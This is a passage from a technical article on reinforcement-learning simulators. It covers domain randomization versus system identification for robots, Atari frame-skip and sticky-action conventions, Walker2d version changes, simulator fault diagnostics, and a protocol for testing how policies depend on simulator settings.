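| Ordinary leg model, heavy randomization | 21.5% |
| Corrected motors | 15.7% |
| Corrected motors and linkage | 9.9% |

Heavy randomization varied the inertia of the leg parts by up to 50% and their mass by up to 30%, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold error in the coupling. However, the measure favours the corrected simulators, because it is based on how well the simulator predicts the robot's behaviour and not on how well the robot walks. Randomization can help a policy walk without making the simulator more accurate.

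In another test, a developer who compared only videos or joint angles would have missed a mismatch in forces. The robot stood in place and rocked its body, with one foot on a force plate. The rocking speed matched the simulation to within 5% for every method, but the error in the force on the foot was 27 newtons with the ordinary model and about 10 with either correction. The correction leaves out backlash, flexible parts and the more complicated kinds of friction.

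### How wide should the ranges be?

The drone example supports both sides of the dispute over randomization. A policy trained for one motor strength overshoots badly if the motors are much stronger, while one trained on strengths randomized over a hundredfold range barely moves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that "Broader is not always better" and that implausible combinations of settings can lead a policy to learn the wrong behavior.

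*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that EPOpt, a robust training method, improved performance under difficult conditions, such as low friction, but reduced it under ordinary ones. This can be worthwhile for a robot that must never fall but a poor choice for one that has to be fast or precise.

Training can also adjust the randomization ranges automatically. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) describes a method that shifts training toward settings where the policy can do well, with a penalty that limits how far the distribution changes. This makes learning easier, but those settings don't necessarily resemble the real robot, so the method doesn't replace measuring the robot.

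Morgenstein and colleagues, from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, say that heavy randomization has fallen out of practice in favour of careful identification, but this seems overstated. For example, *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) combines a fit of the knee motors' limits, much like Spot's, with wide randomization of friction, stiffness and damping.

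More importantly, they argue that precise identification creates a problem they call *simulator lock-in*. Values that reproduce the robot in one simulator may not do so in another, as with the rotor inertia that worked in Isaac Gym and failed in MuJoCo. After a team has spent months matching one simulator to its robot and building tools around it, switching can be too expensive. The team is then limited to the research that this simulator supports.

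For most robots, a sensible compromise is to identify the values that can be measured and randomize the rest. Bao and colleagues note that identification can also provide the ranges for randomization, because it shows how uncertain each value is. If repeated measurements put a knee's friction between 0.15 and 0.21 newton-metres, there is little reason to train with values up to 1. But the range should also cover changes over the robot's working life, such as worn gears and hot motors, which would not show up in measurements from a single day.

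### Learning in an easy simulator first

The two-stage training that Morgenstein and colleagues use for large humanoids also offers a way around lock-in, because the simplified first simulator only has to be easy to learn in. Only the second, the validated simulator, has to match the hardware. For Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid, they followed these steps:

1. A policy learns to walk in IsaacLab, with a simplified body and gentle joint controllers.
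2. At the same time, a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose from its current state.
3. A new policy trains in the validated MuJoCo model, which has stiffer controllers and includes the mechanical linkages in Apollo's joints. It earns a reward for matching the predicted poses.
4. The new policy runs on the real robot without further training.

The new policy can learn the behaviour from the first policy's poses, because the body's shape and joint angles mean the same thing in both simulators. Copying the first policy's actions wouldn't work, because the same joint command produces a different movement in each. The new policy therefore has to learn which commands produce those poses under realistic physics.

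If this works generally, a team could try new simulators and learning methods without repeating the identification. But the evidence is a single case in a position paper, which gives no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained in MuJoCo from the start. The approach also adds a second round of training and still depends on the validated simulator being right. If the first policy learns a movement in the easy simulator that the real motors are too weak to perform, the second policy can only approximate it.

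## How can dependence on simulator settings be tested and reported?

Simulator settings that papers report only in an appendix, or not at all, can give two agents the same published score after very different amounts of training, or different scores for identical movement. To find out how much a result depends on these settings, researchers need to record all of them and run a few tests that change one at a time.

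### Frames, decisions and hours of play

Atari researchers measure training either in game frames or in the agent's decisions. With the usual frame skip of 4, each decision covers four frames, so a common budget of 200 million frames is 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of play. An agent that trains for 200 million decisions plays for about five months.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend counting skipped frames because how often an agent acts is part of its design. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, use "game frames" for all frames and "training frames" for those on which the agent acts. But conventions still differ. Atari-100K, a test of learning from little experience, is named for its 100,000 decisions. These correspond to 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, according to *Understanding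 and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

Frame skips can also multiply. The current Atari environments already skip frames, and many training libraries add a wrapper that skips them again. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports an effective skip of 16 as a result, so its agents made fewer than 4 decisions a second instead of 15. All its Atari runs used the same skip, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with scores from the usual set-up. The double skip may also bring back the problem of blinking objects, because merging the last two frames helps only if they are consecutive, and here they are probably four frames apart.

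### Rewards that add up per step

In Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs earns 1 point per decision for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for effort. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, a decision lasts 0.008 seconds and an episode lasts 1,000 decisions, or 8 seconds. A walker that stands still scores about 1,000, and one that moves at 4 m/s scores about 5,000.

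Suppose someone doubles the frame skip and the walker moves exactly as before. An episode of 1,000 decisions still scores 5,000, but it now covers 64 metres in 16 seconds instead of 32 metres in 8. If the episode is cut to 500 decisions to keep it at 8 seconds, the score falls to 2,500, while the walker's speed and number of falls over those 8 seconds stay the same.

### When a benchmark changes version

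A benchmark's physics can also change while its name stays the same, as happened with Walker2d. In versions 2 to 4, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, so the right foot can push about twice as hard along the ground before it slips. The Farama Foundation notes that the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. A policy trained in version 4 may have learned to slide that foot, and would then be poorly suited to version 5.

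The same release corrected the reward. Earlier versions gave the point for staying upright at every step, even when the walker had fallen. By default a fall ends the episode, so the mistake added only one point per episode. That matters mostly early in training, when episodes are short, and the Farama Foundation says the correction speeds up learning. Because version 5 changed both the friction and the reward, comparing its scores with those from version 4 can't isolate the effect of friction.

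The old environment versions remain available for reproducing earlier results. The Farama Foundation warns that even the same environment version behaves slightly differently between MuJoCo releases, because the order of arithmetic operations affects rounding.

### Sticky actions

An Atari emulator is normally deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always has the same result, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a sequence without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues list Braylan and colleagues' frame-skip experiments among the early demonstrations of this.

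To show this, they tested a program called the Brute, which records every action sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, *sticky actions*, makes the timing of each action slightly unreliable:

```
at every game frame:
    with probability 0.25:  repeat the action from the previous frame
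    otherwise:              carry out the action the agent has chosen
```

A new action starts on time in 75% of cases, and the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. With a frame skip of 4, the chance that an action never takes effect is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. This has little effect on an agent that responds to what is on the screen. But a memorised sequence that needs 100 changes of action to start on exactly the right frame works only about once in three trillion attempts.

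Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two ordinary learning algorithms for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, first without sticky actions and then with them.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
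| Freeway | 1.1 → 0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute's method stops working under sticky actions because the same sequence of actions no longer gives a repeatable result. It was trained from scratch with sticky actions, so this isn't a transfer failure. DQN lost little, but Sarsa's scores fell by up to 19%, so sticky actions may make some games slightly harder even for agents that don't memorise. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports similar results with sticky actions for a much stronger agent.

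Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Many researchers start each game with a random wait of up to 30 frames, but the rest of the game stays deterministic, and in Freeway the wait has no effect. If the frame skip varies randomly, the agent can't react during a long skip. A random delay can't be cancelled, but a sticky action can. In Q*bert, where one extra hop can take the player off a pyramid, an agent with sticky actions can release the joystick before it reaches the edge. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) uses a milder rule for Sonic games, delaying each action by one frame with probability 0.25.

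Determinism can still be useful during training. Ecoffet and colleagues used a program that searched the game Montezuma's Revenge by saving and restoring the emulator's state, and it found action sequences with a mean score of 57,439. They then used PPO to train policies to match those sequences despite sticky actions and random waits at the start, and these policies averaged 43,763. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers removed sequences that exploited a bug in the game before this training. Whether this counts as a fair solution depends on whether the benchmark requires randomness in training or only in testing, so a report should state the rule for each.

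### Checking a simulator against exact constraints

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, who measured Acrobot's energy drift, designed their diagnostic to find errors in the simulator itself. It relies on equations that correct physics must satisfy. Reacher, for example, is a flat arm with two links, 0.10 and 0.11 metres long, so its fingertip must be at

    x = 0.10·cos θ₁ + 0.11·cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the joint angles. If someone types 0.13 for the second link, the fingertip no longer satisfies this equation, but cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 still holds for both angles. The pattern of broken equations therefore points to the kind of mistake. The diagnostic then adjusts one constant at a time to see whether a single wrong value explains the data.

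Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael introduced fifteen faults, one at a time, into their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher. Seven were wrong constants, and the others included a missing force term, a cruder integrator and swapped observations. Without observation noise, the diagnostic located the broken equations in all fifteen cases, identified all seven wrong constants and reported no faults in two correct simulators. With noise of 0.001, it located twelve faults and identified only two of the wrong constants.

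Running the correct and faulty simulators from identical starting states and comparing them step by step was enough to detect all fifteen faults, even with noise. The equations have the advantage of showing what is wrong, but they need smooth motion. The researchers found no usable equations for Hopper or Half Cheetah, where feet hit the ground.

Training is a poor substitute for such checks, because a good learning curve doesn't show that the physics behind it is correct. In one experiment, agents learning Acrobot received extra reward for bringing the pendulum's energy close to its value when upright. They learned just as fast when the energy formula came from a model whose second link was twice as heavy as the real one. The test was lenient, though, because extra rewards of this form can't change which policy is best.

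### What 350 comparisons say about version drift

The researchers then compared published releases of the Gym and Gymnasium libraries and of MuJoCo. They ran both releases in each pair from the same starting states with the same actions. Across 350 pairs in eleven environments, they found no evidence that the dynamics had changed. All 275 pairs for the small classic tasks, such as CartPole, matched bit for bit, and most of the MuJoCo pairs matched or differed only by rounding.

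Thirteen pairs of double-pendulum simulations drifted far apart, even though they agreed to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after one step. The motion is chaotic, so the gap grew tenfold about every 32 to 42 steps. After 400 steps, the difference would have looked like a major change in the physics, so it is better to compare simulations after the first step.

The audit is good evidence that upgrading the library doesn't change these environments, although the figure of 350 overstates its size, because eleven releases form 55 pairs but only ten successive upgrades. More importantly, the audit compared each environment only with the same version of itself, such as Reacher-v4 with Reacher-v4. It never compared version 4 with version 5, and it left out Walker2d, so it couldn't have found the change in foot friction. It supports upgrading the library while keeping the environment version fixed, but not mixing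 scores from different environment versions.

It also revealed a stale reading in Reacher's observations. After each step, the observation contains the new joint angles but a fingertip position from an intermediate stage of the calculation. The mismatch is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect any score, and one extra call to MuJoCo removes it. The same kind of mistake can be larger in other environments. Version 5 of the MuJoCo environments corrected some reported positions that were a whole physics step old, an error of 2 cm for a robot moving at 2 m/s with a 0.01-second step. Tassa and colleagues avoid the problem in dm_control by recomputing positions after every step.

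Finding no errors in one physics library is little evidence that others are correct. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, tested four physics engines, including Google's Brax and NVIDIA's Warp, by checking basic consequences of physical law. One check was that two different starting states must not end in the same final state. Of roughly 80,000 inputs, 5,932 produced wrong results. This proportion isn't an error rate for walking robots, because many inputs can share one bug and the tests assumed no friction.

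### A test protocol, worked on Walker2d

Suppose a team has trained ten policies in Walker2d-v5, with different random seeds, and wants to know which settings they depend on. It first records the configuration:

```
environment     Walker2d-v5, gymnasium 1.3.0, mujoco 3.2.7
timing          physics step 0.002 s, frame skip 4, interval 0.008 s
episode         1,000 decisions = 8 s, ends early after a fall
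foot friction   1.9 on both feet
training        decisions, simulated hours, discount factor, seeds
score           mean speed, share of episodes with a fall
```

The timing tests then look like this:

| Test | Physics step | Frame skip | Decision interval | Decisions in 8 s | Discount if retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.002 s | 4 | 0.008 s | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Finer physics | 0.001 s | 8 | 0.008 s | 1,000 | 0.99 |
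| Faster decisions | 0.002 s | 2 | 0.004 s | 2,000 | 0.995 |
| Slower decisions | 0.002 s | 8 | 0.016 s | 500 | 0.98 |

The team first runs the finished policies at a shorter physics timestep, without further training. If speed and the number of falls stay the same, the gait doesn't rely on errors that shrink with the timestep. The physics could still be wrong, because an incorrect mass is equally incorrect at every timestep. If the policies do worse, the team trains new ones at a timestep of 0.001 seconds. If the new policies match the original speed, the old ones were merely fitted to the coarser simulation. If the new policies are still slower, the longer timestep may have allowed a gait that accurate physics doesn't, and a video should help show whether it did.

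To test dependence on the decision interval, an experimenter can hold the physics step at 0.002 seconds, as in Farrahi and Mahmood's experiments, and change how often the policy acts. If policies trained at 0.008 seconds perform worse at another interval without retraining, they depend on their training interval, but 0.008 seconds isn't necessarily the best interval for walking. If retraining at 0.016 seconds produces a faster walker, this algorithm learns better at that interval with these settings. That wouldn't show that walking needs fewer decisions, because an agent acting every 0.008 seconds could produce the same behavior by repeating each action once.

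Next comes friction. Version 5 accepts a custom model file, so the team can set the right foot back to 0.9 and leave the reward alone. Suppose the speeds are as follows:

| Trained with | Tested at 1.9 | Tested at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right foot at 1.9 | 4.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Right foot at 0.9 | – | 3.8 m/s |

The original policies lose 1.5 m/s. Retrained policies are only 0.2 m/s slower than the originals were at 1.9, so about 0.2 m/s of the loss comes from the task being harder and 1.3 m/s from the original policies being poorly suited to the new setting. The same comparison works for gravity or mass. Changing one setting at a time can miss the effects of combinations, such as a heavy torso on a slippery floor, so the team should finish with a few tests that change the most important settings together.

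The team should test the policies in a second engine last, because switching engines changes so much at once. They should first check that both engines use the same masses, motor limits and order of observations, then put the walker in the same state in each and compare a single step. If the walker still walks in the second engine, the policies don't depend strongly on whatever differs between the two. If it falls, the team can't tell from this test which difference was responsible. Neither result reveals an error that both engines share, like the missing joint friction on the six-legged Saturn Lite.

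The number of seeds the team needs depends on the comparison. When the same policies run under two settings, the team can compare each policy with itself, which removes most of the variation between seeds. If finer physics makes all ten policies slower, or all ten faster, the probability of this happening by chance is 2 in 1,024. With five policies, it would be 2 in 32.

Retraining under each setting produces two separate groups of policies, so the comparison needs more seeds. If the setting had no effect, every policy in one group would still outscore every policy in the other 10% of the time with three policies per group, and 0.8% of the time with five. A comparison with so few seeds can also miss a real effect, so the team should publish every policy's score and the range of differences consistent with the data.
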